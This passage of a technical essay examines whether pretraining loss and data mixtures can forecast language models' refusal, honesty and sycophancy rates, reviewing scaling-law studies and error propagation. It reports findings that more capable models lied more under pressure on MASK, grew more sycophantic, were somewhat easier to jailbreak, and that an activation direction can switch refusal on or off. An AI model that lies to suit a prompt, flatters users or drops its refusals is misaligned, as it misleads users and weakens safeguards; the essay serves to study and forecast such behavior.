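Loss alone also cannot predict the behavior in both columns of the table, because the columns come from the same models and so have the same loss on any fixed text. At a dose of 75%, the model turned down the extra resources about 95% of the time with reasoning on and 57% with it off. Predicting behavior from that loss would require a separate curve for each setting.

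## Whether the sigmoid link carries over to refusal and honesty rates

The experiments on harmful and misaligned text measured behavior directly, without using the loss. The obvious candidate for predicting a refusal or honesty rate from the loss is the sigmoid that works for benchmark accuracy. Researchers don't appear to have fitted one to either behavior, so the evidence for or against it comes from work done for other purposes.

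The sigmoid suits accuracy on a multiple-choice test because guessing sets a floor calculable in advance and the ceiling is close to 100%. Each question also has one correct answer, so the developer knows which text to measure the loss on. The score rises as that loss falls, because a model that gives the correct answer a higher probability usually picks it more often.

### Behaviors that follow general ability

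Some measures of behavior rise or fall steadily as models improve, which is the best reason to expect the link to carry over. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined 12 ability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated that score's rank correlation with various safety measures. In the table, a positive correlation means that more able models behaved better.

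| Measure | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognizing everyday moral norms) | 82% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81% |
| BBQ, questions with enough context | 77% |
| WinoGender | 76% |
| Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | −31% |
| BBQ, questions with too little context | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI (avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games) | −50% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

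For comparison, the average correlation between two of the ability benchmarks was 67.5%. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer, therefore correlated with general ability about as strongly as the ability benchmarks correlated with each other. Sycophancy got worse as ability rose, but a forecast can account for this by reversing the slope of the link. The correlation was almost the same in base models (−66%), so post-training didn't create it.

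Scores on the two halves of BBQ moved in opposite directions, which may be why small models improved so little on the combined task in the suite Gadre and colleagues used.

The measures at the top of the table mostly test what a model knows, and those at the bottom mostly test what it tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring. Among the tendencies, only sycophancy correlated strongly with capability. If the scores follow a bell curve, its correlation of −67% means the more able model was the more sycophantic one in about three of every four pairs. The −31% for jailbreaks means the more able model was easier to jailbreak in about six of every ten pairs, which is not much more than chance.

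Pretraining loss can still predict performance after post-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with lower pretraining loss consistently performed better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Loss predicted performance less well just before reinforcement learning, when the models had only had supervised fine-tuning.

That result concerns an ability and may not extend to refusal. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems rewards every model for correct answers, so the remaining differences between models come largely from what they learned in pretraining. But the reward for refusing depends on the developer's policy, so two developers could train equally good base models to refuse at very different rates.

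### Refusal rates at different stages of training

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues measured how refusal changes during post-training in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026). They asked 26 models 864 survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Of the 864 questions, 29 covered topics that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence and religious tolerance. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 refused these sensitive questions when it had to answer as a person from one of the countries. The last column shows how close its other answers were to the survey average, where 1 is a perfect match.

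| Stage | Refusal rate | Closeness of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.48 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.60 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.67 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.67 |

All four versions come from the same pretraining run, so a link from pretraining loss to refusal rate would predict the same rate for each. The actual rates differ by a factor of almost four.

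Supervised fine-tuning cut the base model's 20.5% by more than half, so that figure isn't a floor. It may not even reflect refusal in the usual sense. Zahraei and colleagues used a small language model to judge replies and counted any that it classified as declining to give a number on the survey's scale. A base model may fail to give a number simply because its reply strays from the question.

Refusal rates have no natural ceiling. The best rate is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, so a developer would need at least one sigmoid link for each type of request.

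Refusals are also harder to define than correct answers. Three people checked 500 replies that the judge had labeled as refusals and found that 27% contained a real answer. Some models said they had no data on the subject and then gave a number anyway. Correcting for this changed little for most models. But one small model's excess refusal, the gap between its refusal rates on sensitive and harmless questions, fell from 20.5 points to 1.9, and an error that large would matter more than the choice of curve.

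### Model size and excess refusal

Across 17 post-trained models of known size, Zahraei and colleagues found no regular relationship between size and excess refusal (rank correlation 0.17, p = 0.52). They concluded that the training recipe matters more than size. Larger models usually have lower losses, so if refusal depended on loss, it should vary with size in a regular way.

With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so a moderate effect of size is still possible. Size is also an imperfect proxy for loss, which also depends on the amount of training text. Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences, but the results still conflict. Excess refusal was 25.3 points for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and 9.8 for the 7-billion-parameter version. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the refusal rate on sensitive questions fell to 0.7% as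 size increased from 4 to 12 billion parameters, then rose to 5.2% at 27 billion. A sigmoid can't fall and then rise, but at rates this low the dip may be due to chance.

Refusal also didn't mean that a model lacked the answer. Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities models gave to the possible answers when they refused a sensitive question. These were slightly closer to the survey results than the answers the models gave freely (0.718 compared with 0.690). What a model had learned in pretraining set almost no limit on how often it refused. In another test, the researchers strengthened or removed a direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. This moved the refusal rate anywhere from 0% to 100% without changing the weights.

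### Refusals in the pretraining data

The pretraining mixture can affect refusal. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text in which they rewrote harmful passages to explain the dangers. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a request, and then turned those dialogues into educational articles about ethics. They also inserted a marker into unsafe text so the models would learn to recognize such text.

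Maini and colleagues reported *attack success*, the share of harmful prompts for which a model gives harmful help. Attack success and refusal rates need not add up to 100%, because a model that replies with nonsense neither helps nor refuses. Attack success was 44% for the ordinary base model and 11% for the one trained on the modified data. After the same safety tuning, it was close to zero for all models. But when they fine-tuned the models on grade-school math problems, which have nothing to do with safety, the gap returned.

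The next table shows attack success after this last step for different pretraining data. Each of the last three rows adds one kind of text to the data in the row above, except for the rewritten text, which is an alternative to filtering alone.

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten | 33.6% |
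| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With articles about ethics as well | 20.0% |

A link fitted right after safety tuning would have been almost flat, and no help in choosing a mixture, because every model scored near zero. The models differed only before safety tuning and after the math training. A forecast of refusal therefore has to be for a specific stage of training, unlike a forecast of base-model accuracy, which involves only one stage.

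Standard benchmark scores wouldn't have revealed the differences either, since the models trained on modified data scored about as well as the ordinary one. These results also can't supply a mixing law for refusal, because Maini and colleagues either included each kind of text or left it out, without varying the amount. The refusal dialogues lowered attack success by 8.5 points, but the experiments didn't test the effect of using half or twice as many.

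### Sycophancy and refusal moving apart

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested whether less sycophantic models are more likely to refuse harmful requests, using three Qwen3.5 base models. If they are, a developer might be able to forecast sycophancy, which follows general ability fairly closely, and infer refusal from the result.

Each model was fine-tuned on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones. Some runs also added a pattern of activations associated with sycophancy during training, so that training would shift the weights less toward sycophancy, and removed the pattern before testing. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this cut the largest model's sycophancy rate by 53.5 percentage points but raised its refusal rate on harmful requests by only 1.7 points, or about five of 296 requests. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points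 and refusal fell by 7.1. Adding random patterns sometimes raised refusal as much as the sycophancy pattern did.

The exception was when Wang and colleagues added a short plea to each harmful request, such as an appeal to trust the user's judgment. Fine-tuning on sycophantic answers had cut refusal of these requests by 8 to 28 points, and the best versions of the treatment recovered 15 to 26 points. This recovery is less certain than the other results because the researchers treated these training recipes as exploratory and used stronger doses than in most of the direct test.

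Even two closely related behaviors need separate links, and refusal needs more than one because the same model can refuse a request and then help when the user adds two sentences of flattery.

### Knowing the truth and saying it

Honesty is hard to test because a false answer may be a lie or a mistake. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *The MASK Benchmark*, defining accuracy as agreement between a model's belief and the facts, and honesty as agreement between its statement and its belief. To find the belief, they asked a neutral question three times and checked that the answers were consistent. They then gave the model a reason to lie about the same fact, for example by asking it to write a press statement for a company that would benefit from a false figure.

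Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but also to lie more. Compute had a rank correlation of 87% with accuracy and −60% with honesty. Any link from loss to honesty would therefore have to slope the opposite way from the link between loss and accuracy, even when both are measured on the same facts.

Some of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. MASK counts an answer as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief that the answer contradicts, and the honesty score is the share of cases without a lie. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so more of their answers could count as lies. A very weak model could get a nearly perfect honesty score because it has almost no consistent beliefs, whereas it would score near chance on a multiple-choice benchmark.

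The honesty score also depends on how researchers count evasive replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4% because it lied in 26.6% of cases, but no model in the main comparison was plainly honest in more than 46%. In many of the remaining cases, models avoided the question or had no clear belief, so there are at least three possible outcomes, while a sigmoid describes a choice between two.

Post-training, prompts and activation steering also had large effects on honesty, even with pretraining loss unchanged. DeepSeek-V3 lied in 53.5% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 42.9%, although DeepSeek built both on the same base model. Telling Llama 2 7B to be honest raised its score by 12.2 points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the MASK honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2% by adjusting the model's activations during generation.

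TruthfulQA, an older benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, shows how a trend can mislead even when the test mostly measures knowledge. In early studies, larger models did worse because they repeated misconceptions more often. The trend reversed as models grew further, and by 2024 scores rose with ability. This is probably because pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, which includes many false beliefs. A better model would learn those first and only later learn which contexts call for the correct answer. A sigmoid fitted to the early models would have forecast that truthfulness would keep falling, because the curve can't change direction.

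### Correction effort as a different quantity

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reports on three behaviors in Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, agreement with a user's stated view rose from 61% to 96%, and the share of false answers on TruthfulQA fell from 53% to 12%. The share of risky answers to questions about topics such as power-seeking and self-preservation stayed between 37% and 48%.

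Of these behaviors, agreement with the user comes closest to meeting the sigmoid's conditions. Each question has two options, so a model that ignores the user's view should match it about half the time. The floor is therefore near 50% and the ceiling is 100%, with a steady rise in between. For risky answers, the curve would be almost flat, so knowing the loss would add almost nothing to the prediction.

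Starting from these rates, Canale mainly measured how much training it takes to bring each behavior down to a target. The compute needed to correct false answers scaled as model size to the power of −0.05, so a model ten times as large needed slightly less. For risky answers the exponent was 0.48, so a model ten times as large needed about three times as much. For sycophancy the exponent was 0.89, but this estimate was too uncertain to show whether compute grew more slowly than model size.

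The effort needed to correct a behavior can't stand in for the behavior's rate. Sycophancy rose steeply with size, but larger models didn't need more examples to correct it. For false answers, much of the apparent advantage of large models came from starting closer to the target. The exponent was 0.09 for the original target, but rose to 0.57 when Canale used the same method to measure the effort to halve each model's own error rate. The pilot also provides little evidence about honesty, because a false answer on TruthfulQA may be a sincere mistake. For that reason, the paper uses the term "truthfulness" for this part of the study, which Canale had registered as "honesty".

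### One token in a 500-token document

Even if refusal followed the loss perfectly, the usual kind of loss would barely register it. Take an invented document of 500 tokens that contains a harmful request and a reply, and suppose that the first token of the reply decides whether the assistant refuses. If training raises the probability of the refusing token from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls from 2.303 to 0.105, a drop of 2.197. Averaged over the document, the drop is

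2.197/500 = 0.0044 nats per token

The model has gone from usually complying to usually refusing, while its loss has changed by less than 0.005 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural).

A mixing law can't predict changes that small. When Chen and colleagues fitted the exponential law to SlimPajama data, its typical error was about 0.03, nearly seven times the drop. Including the linear laws they also tested brings the average error to about 0.022, still five times the drop. Forecasts for new mixtures would probably be worse. An error of 0.03 nats per token adds up to 15 nats over the whole document, compared with 2.2 nats for the decision to refuse.

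The example also generously assumes that every held-out document contains such a decision. If only one in a hundred does, the average loss falls by 0.00004.

Two things could make the change easier to detect. First, if a mixing law makes nearly the same error for two similar mixtures, the errors mostly cancel when a developer compares the mixtures, though they would have to cancel very precisely. Second, a mixture with more refusals would also lower the loss on the rest of the reply, because the model would learn how refusals are usually worded. That drop could be large enough to measure, but a model can learn the wording without becoming more likely to begin a refusal.

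### Log-odds as the middle quantity

A better quantity to put between the mixture and the refusal rate is the log-odds of refusing against complying, calculated separately for each prompt x:

m(x) = ln P(refuse | x) − ln P(comply | x)

When the two outcomes are equally likely, m is 0. If they are the only outcomes, the probability of refusing is

P(refuse | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−m(x)))

This is again a sigmoid, but its floor of 0 and ceiling of 1 come from the definition, so the developer doesn't have to estimate them. In the example above, m rises by 4.4, from −2.2 to 2.2. That is a thousand times the change in the document's average loss, because the other 499 tokens no longer dilute it.

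Wang and colleagues use the same form to explain their training method, treating the choice between a sycophantic continuation and an alternative as a logistic function of a margin. They assume that adding the activation pattern shifts the margin in proportion to the dose, and offer this only as an approximation for small changes. Zahraei and colleagues also modeled refusal on the logistic scale. In their fit, asking a sensitive question instead of a harmless one multiplied the odds of refusal by 1.8, while asking how an average person would answer, instead of telling the model to play that person, multiplied them by 0.45.

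The effects of a data mixture might add up in the same way. A developer could start with the simplest mixing law, m(x) = c + Σ_j t_j r_j, where r_j is the share of domain j and c and t_j are coefficients. Unlike a loss, m can take any positive or negative value, so a linear formula can't predict an impossible one. It is unknown whether real mixtures behave this way. Gu and colleagues found thresholds for learning facts, which suggests that refusal text might have no effect until its share reaches some minimum.

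To measure m, a developer could compare the total losses of a written refusal and a written helpful reply to the same prompt, much as Graf and colleagues compared two completions. Predicting each loss separately and then subtracting would be risky. For replies of 20 tokens, if each predicted loss were independently off by 0.03 per token, m would typically be off by about 0.85, enough to turn a true refusal rate of 50% into a predicted rate of 70%.

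But two written replies can't cover all the ways of refusing or helping. The alternative is to sample many replies and have a judge sort them, which requires more replies when refusals are rare. With 100 replies to one prompt, the standard error of m is about 0.33 if the model refuses 10% of the time and about 1.0 if it refuses 1% of the time.

To predict the refusal rate, the developer has to forecast how m varies across prompts as well as its average. Suppose one model has m = 0 on every prompt, while another has m = 4 on half of them and m = −4 on the rest. Both refuse 50% of the time. If a new mixture raises m by 1 on every prompt, the first model's rate rises to 73% but the second's only to 52%, because its refusal probabilities were already close to 0% or 100%, where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

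Log-odds would still not account for replies that fit neither category, such as a refusal followed by the answer. Adding a third outcome would help, but the developer would then have to forecast a second set of log-odds. Log-odds would also not reflect the effect of user pressure unless the test prompts included it. For honesty, the two outcomes would be stating a belief and contradicting it, so the developer would first have to establish what the model believes, which could also change with the mixture.

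Post-training is a harder problem because it can change the log-odds substantially with very little data. Canale's largest base model agreed with the user 96% of the time, which is a log-odds of 3.2. In two of three runs, 128 to 256 training examples brought the rate down to the target of 55% or less, a log-odds of at most 0.2. In those two runs, a perfect forecast for the base model would have been wrong by about 3 in log-odds after post-training.

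## Where errors enter the chain and how they compound

Each curve in a two-stage forecast adds its own error, and where accuracy changes steeply with loss, a small error in predicted loss can become a large error in predicted accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple argue that this makes two-stage forecasting worse than predicting accuracy directly. They tested both approaches on the same models in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (December 2025, later at ICLR 2026).

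### Apple's direct law

The direct law relates accuracy Q to training computation C:

−log Q = A/C^α

A and α are positive constants that differ between benchmarks. As C grows, the right side shrinks toward zero and accuracy approaches 100%. On multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Suppose a model has a rescaled accuracy of 50% and α is 0.2. Then −log Q is 0.69. Ten times as much computation cuts it to 0.44, which raises rescaled accuracy to 65%. On a test with four options per question, ordinary accuracy would rise from 62.5% to 73.4%.

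The training data was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics, and each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Each prediction method was fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, then used to forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The two-stage methods first predicted task loss, then converted it to accuracy with a linear or sigmoid function. A second direct method, the "broken" power law, joins two power laws with a smooth bend.

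| Method | Relative error on larger models | Error in points | R-squared on the fitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 1.96% | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Broken power law | 2.71% | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, linear link | 6.67% | 4.4 | 0.943 |
| Two-stage, sigmoid link | 6.35% | 4.7 | 0.974 |

The direct law's 1.96% is its average error on five multiple-choice tests (ARC-Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), so the comparison apparently covers only those five. Its average error over all 12 benchmarks in the paper was 4.72%, including errors of 9.67% on GSM8K and 13.43% on LBPP, a coding test.

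The direct law also needed less computation to become reliable. When Krajewski and colleagues moved the cutoff between the runs used for fitting and the runs being forecast, the two-stage versions needed much larger fitting runs before their errors stayed below 10%.

### Whether compounding explains the gap

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to compounding, in which the link amplifies errors in the predicted loss. But their table gives only each method's total error, not how much came from each stage. They could have separated the two stages' errors by applying the link to the larger models' actual losses, as Bhagia and colleagues did for OLMo 2. If the 4.7-point error then fell to about one point, most of it would have come from the predicted loss, whereas if it barely changed, most would have come from the link.

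Another of their tests suggests that the predicted loss caused much of the error. When they fitted sigmoids from measured task loss to accuracy, the typical error on the same five benchmarks was only about one point. This isn't conclusive, because a curve can match the models it was fitted to and still be inaccurate for larger ones.

On average, both two-stage versions had a lower R-squared on the training data than either direct method, so some of their poor forecasts could come from curves that fitted less well. The paper states that the two-stage versions often fit the training data better but extrapolate worse. That may be true of some benchmarks, and the paper shows ARC Challenge as an example.

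The sigmoid chain's larger error probably doesn't come mainly from having more constants to fit. The broken power law has six constants, about as many as the chain, yet its error was less than half as large.

A forecast with an added stage can still be accurate. The method in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* chains three fits, and its forecast of a full benchmark score was only 0.28 points off, though averaging over 17 tasks probably helped.

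### The opposite result from FLP

Chen and colleagues, who developed FLP, found that predicting scores through loss worked much better than predicting them directly. The main direct formula they tested was a plain power law, P = (C/C_M)^α, where P is the score and C_M and α are constants. With a positive exponent, this curve can't level off as a benchmark nears 100%. Krajewski and colleagues used a different direct formula, rejecting a plain power law because it can't follow an S-shaped rise.

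The formula can't explain the whole disagreement, though. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues tried a power law for the logarithm of the score, which is close to Apple's law and follows OpenAI's method for GPT-4. This power law still did worse than FLP on every benchmark, and its forecasts for HumanEval and TriviaQA were very unstable.

The amount of data is a more likely reason. On most benchmarks, only three of Chen and colleagues' finished models beat chance, and only their link from loss to performance could also use checkpoints from unfinished runs. Apple had dozens of finished models at the same token-to-parameter ratio, and left out any that scored less than five points above chance.

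Chen and colleagues also argue that computation alone can't determine a score, because two runs with equal budgets can differ in model size, training length and learning rate. Loss reflects all of these. Apple's answer for size and length is to give each its own term:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. On held-out runs with large budgets or unusually long training, this version had an average error of 1.8 points. A developer can therefore account for over-training without using a loss.

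Direct prediction still fails when the small models score near zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a direct sigmoid to Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs. Its forecast for the largest model, which scored 25.9% on GSM8K, was 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to 10^22 FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points.

Their solution was to give the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some words hidden. With half the words visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOPs scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the amount of computation, so they fitted one sigmoid to both and used it to predict accuracy without help. In a version that mixed in a stronger model's predictions for each token, they could forecast the largest model's accuracy to within three points using models trained with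 up to 10^20 FLOPs.

Another option is to use accuracy on a predictable subset of questions, rather than loss, as the middle step of the chain. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu et al., 2026) forecasts this accuracy and then converts it into a score for the full benchmark. The average error was 1.55% over eight benchmarks for a 70-billion-parameter model.

### A direct law for each mixture

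Apple's law has no term for the data mixture, so its constants apply only to the corpus that produced them. Krajewski and colleagues showed this by training another set of models on C4 alone, at 44 compute budgets between 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOPs. Scores on code and mathematics fell to chance. On eight other benchmarks, the C4 models scored more than ten points above chance, and the law fitted those scores well with new constants.

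The law may therefore have the same shape for many mixtures, but a developer comparing 20 of them would need 20 sets of runs. The developer could avoid this by letting A and α depend on the shares of the sources, much as a mixing law does. That would be hard to do for code, because a model that solves no programming problems has Q = 0, which makes −log Q infinite. The model's code loss is still finite, and the developer can use it to compare mixtures.

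This is the best argument for keeping loss in the chain when choosing a mixture. When the mixture is fixed and dozens of small models clearly beat chance, Apple's direct law is simpler and probably more accurate.

### How the link magnifies an error

The slope of the link determines how much an error in loss matters. The sigmoid link can be written as

Acc = floor + A · p, with p = 1/(1 + exp(k(L − L0)))

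Here p is the fraction of the distance from floor to ceiling that the model has covered, and A is now that full distance, not the constant in Apple's law. Differentiating with respect to L gives the slope:

S = A · k · p · (1 − p)

A small increase in loss lowers accuracy by about S times that increase. The slope S is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is greatest when p is one half and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1.

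In the invented coding-test example, A is 0.75, k is 6 and L0 is 1.8. At a code share of 30%, the predicted loss is 1.66, p is 0.70 and predicted accuracy is 77.5%. The slope is 0.75 × 6 × 0.70 × 0.30, or about 0.94. The table shows how errors in different parts of the chain would change the forecast.

| Source of error | Size of error | Approximate change in predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | 0.03 nats | 2.8 points |
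| Midpoint of the link | 0.1 nats | 9.4 points |
| Steepness of the link | 7 instead of 6 | 2.2 points |
| Ceiling of the link | 3 points | 2.1 points |

The loss error of 0.03 is typical of the exponential mixing law's fit to SlimPajama data. The midpoint error is hypothetical, but links do shift when the training data change. Since the link depends only on L − L0, a 0.1 shift in the midpoint has the same effect as a 0.1 error in the loss.

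The slope only approximates the effect of larger errors, because the link is curved. Actual accuracy is 10.4 points below the forecast if the true midpoint is 0.1 lower than the fitted one, and 8.2 points above the forecast if it is 0.1 higher.

These figures also rest on the assumption that average loss alone determines accuracy. The network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, which uses the losses on individual tokens, had an average error of 1.99 points, compared with about 3.6 for sigmoid links. The predicted accuracy could therefore be wrong even if the predicted average loss were exactly right.

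### Independent and related errors

If the errors in the predicted loss and the link's midpoint are independent, their squares add. The combined error in the example is

√(2.8² + 9.4²) = 9.8 points

Combining the loss and midpoint errors by the standard rule gives a total well below the 12.2 points that simple addition would give, and most of it comes from the midpoint error. Halving the loss error would reduce the total to about 9.5 points, while halving the midpoint error would reduce it to 5.5, so a developer in this position would gain more by spending the next runs on the link. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses the same rule to combine the uncertainties in two measured exponents.

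If the errors are related, the combined error becomes

σ_Acc = S · √(σ_L² + σ_0² − 2ρσ_Lσ_0)

σ_L and σ_0 are the typical errors in the predicted loss and the midpoint, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose that a flaw in the held-out text makes every measured loss 0.05 too high. The predicted loss and the midpoint both end up 0.05 too high, and the forecast doesn't change. With the errors in the table, perfect positive correlation would cut the total to about 6.6 points, and perfect negative correlation would raise it to 12.3. Both patterns occur in practice, since the two stages' errors partly canceled on one of the benchmarks that Bhagia and colleagues forecast and added up on another.

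Errors common to two forecasts matter less for choosing a mixture than errors that differ between them. In the example, predicted accuracy is 77.5% at a code share of 30% and 87.0% at 40%. If the true midpoint is 0.1 lower for both mixtures, the actual scores are 67.1% and 79.3%. Both forecasts are far too high, but the developer still picks the better mixture.

If the midpoint is lower only for the mixture with 40% code, the scores are 77.5% and 79.3%, and most of the expected gain disappears. The predicted losses differ by 0.12 nats, so a larger shift would reverse the order. More generally, when two links have the same shape, a shift between them larger than the gap in loss can give the mixture with the higher loss the better score.

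### Small runs with a large influence

The error in the predicted loss depends heavily on which small runs are inaccurate. Lourie and colleagues worked this out in *Small-Scale Experiments* for a power law whose irreducible loss is known. On logarithmic axes the fit is then a straight line, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the measured values. The weight on run j, called its *leverage*, is

h_j = 1/n + (u_j − ū)(u* − ū)/Σ_i (u_i − ū)²

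n is the number of runs, u_j is the logarithm of run j's scale (here, its computation), ū is the average of these logarithms, and u* is the value for the target.

If a forecast for 10^22 FLOPs uses five runs evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, measuring the largest run's removable loss 1% too high raises the forecast by 1.4%. The same error in the middle run raises it by only 0.2%, and in the smallest run it lowers the forecast by 1%. A badly tuned learning rate could therefore do more harm in the largest run than in the middle one.

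Independent errors of 1% in every run would give a typical error of 1.9% at 10^22 FLOPs and 3.2% at 10^24. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows the same widening with synthetic runs. It adds that estimating the irreducible loss increases the uncertainty, and that a change in the data distribution or the optimization can change the curve. No calculation based on the original small runs can measure the error from such a change.

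### Why the flat ends mislead

When benchmark accuracy is near its ceiling, as in Llama 3's forecast for ARC Challenge, a chain can look accurate even if it predicts loss badly. In the example, at p = 0.97, a loss error of 0.03 would change accuracy by only 0.4 points.

Where loss hardly affects accuracy, measuring accuracy reveals little about the link between them. Suppose a small model scores 26.5% on a 1,000-question test with a floor of 25%. Chance alone gives that score a standard error of 1.4 points, and accuracy in this range changes by only about 9 points per nat of loss. Even if the developer already knew the link's steepness, floor and ceiling, they could use this score to locate its midpoint only to within about 0.16 nats. For the mixture with 30% code, this makes the predicted accuracy uncertain by 15 points.

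Halving the uncertainty with more models near the floor takes four times as many. A single model near the middle of the curve reduces it far more. At the midpoint, where accuracy is 62.5%, the same test would locate the midpoint to within about 0.014 nats. The best models for fitting the link are therefore in the region where errors in predicted loss change predicted accuracy the most, and they are often large enough to need a lot of compute.

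### The bias from picking the best forecast

Choosing the mixture with the highest predicted score introduces a further error, even if the forecasts are right on average, because the winner tends to be a mixture whose forecast is too high. Suppose 20 mixtures would all score the same and their forecasts have independent errors of 2.8 points. The highest forecast would be about 5.2 points too high on average. With 100 mixtures, it would be about 7 points too high.

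Real mixtures differ in their true scores, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the true scores of the 20 mixtures have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best forecast will be about 7.7 points above the group's average score, but the chosen mixture's true score will be about 4.1 points above it, so the forecast will be about 3.6 points too high.

An error shared by every forecast doesn't add to this bias, because it leaves the order unchanged. Similar mixtures have similar errors, so testing every code share from 0% to 50% is much less harmful than testing 51 unrelated mixtures. The risk is greatest when the search can reach extreme shares, where there are few small runs to constrain the curve. The penalty in Olmix limits such moves.

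Training a model on the chosen mixture, as Chen and colleagues did with FLP-M, gives a score free of this bias, as long as the developer didn't use that score to choose the mixture. If a developer trains ten finalists and reports the highest score, that score will again tend to be too high, though the errors will be smaller.

### Post-training as a third factor

For an assistant's behavior, the forecast must also cover post-training. A simple hypothetical model uses log-odds:

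a = c + s · b

b is the base model's log-odds of refusing a request, a is the assistant's, s is the fraction of a difference between base models that survives post-training, and c is what post-training adds for every mixture. For small errors, the error in the assistant's log-odds is

Δa ≈ s · Δb + b · Δs + Δc

The first term comes from the mixing law and the link, and the other two come from post-training. The error in the refusal rate is approximately p(1 − p)Δa, where p is now the refusal rate.

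Suppose two base models differ by 2 in log-odds, and the assistant made from the less cautious one refuses 50% of the time. If 30% of the difference carries over to the assistants, the other assistant refuses 65% of the time, and if 60% carries over, it refuses 77%. Even a perfect forecast for the base models would therefore leave 12 points of uncertainty in the second assistant's refusal rate. Tice and colleagues found that the share carried over varied similarly widely, although they measured it in percentage points instead of log-odds.

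When the forecast difference between assistants is s times the base models' difference, the relative errors in the two factors combine like the independent errors above. For example, a 20% error in the base models' difference and a 40% error in s give an error of about 45% in the forecast. Reversals in some pretraining experiments suggest that s can be negative. If the forecast uses a positive s when the true value is negative, it favors the wrong mixture however accurate the first two stages are.

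The constant c cancels in a comparison of two mixtures with identical post-training, but it affects the actual refusal rate. If the estimate of c is off by 1, the true rate could be 73% or 27% when the forecast is 50%. It may therefore be possible to rank mixtures by their effect on refusal even when the rate itself can't be predicted.

Post-training can also change benchmark accuracy, so Krajewski and colleagues limit their law to pretraining and note that instruction and preference training may require extra terms.

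### Checks for a careful study

A study of the whole chain should report separate errors for the loss forecast, the link from loss to behavior, and the full prediction, as Bhagia and colleagues did. This takes no extra training, because the developer measures the target's loss anyway. The study should also fit a direct law to the same runs. Otherwise, a difference in the number of models or the use of checkpoints could determine which method looks more accurate, as may have happened with FLP.

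The next check is to hold out data that differs from the fitted data in the same way the real forecast target will. To test extrapolation to larger models, the developer should hold out the largest of the small runs, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* suggests, and repeat some runs with new random seeds. To test a new mixture, the developer should exclude every run and checkpoint from that mixture when fitting both the mixing law and the link. Holding out random checkpoints is much too easy a test because other checkpoints from the same run remain in the fit.

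Refitting the curves with each run left out in turn shows whether the forecast depends heavily on a single run. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) does this for curves that predict downstream error, and also compares three ways of weighting the runs: equally, by relative error, and with extra weight on the largest. The curves for byte-level models were more sensitive than those for token-level models, both to leaving out a run and to changing the weights. If a reasonable change in weighting reverses the predicted ranking of two mixtures, the developer has no good basis for choosing between them.

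A forecast also needs an interval, and Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that their average errors don't provide one. They suggest *bootstrapping*, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data. When the forecast is used to choose a mixture, each repetition should resample whole training runs, refit both curves and search for the best mixture again. The spread of the results then accounts for errors that are correlated across the two stages, and shows how often the preferred mixture changes. It won't show whether a link in the chain changes on a kind of data missing from every run.

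The final test is to train the chosen mixture and a sensible default at the target size, preferably with several seeds each. The developer should record both forecasts and the expected gap beforehand. On a 1,000-question test, a score of 77.5% has a standard error of 1.3 points from the choice of questions alone, so one close result is weak evidence that the method is accurate to within a point.

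For refusal or honesty, the study should put several base models trained on different mixtures through the same post-training and measure the log-odds on the same prompts before and after. Testing the formula for a requires at least three mixtures, because a straight line always fits two points. Repeating the study with a second post-training recipe would show whether s is fixed by the pretraining data or changes with the recipe.
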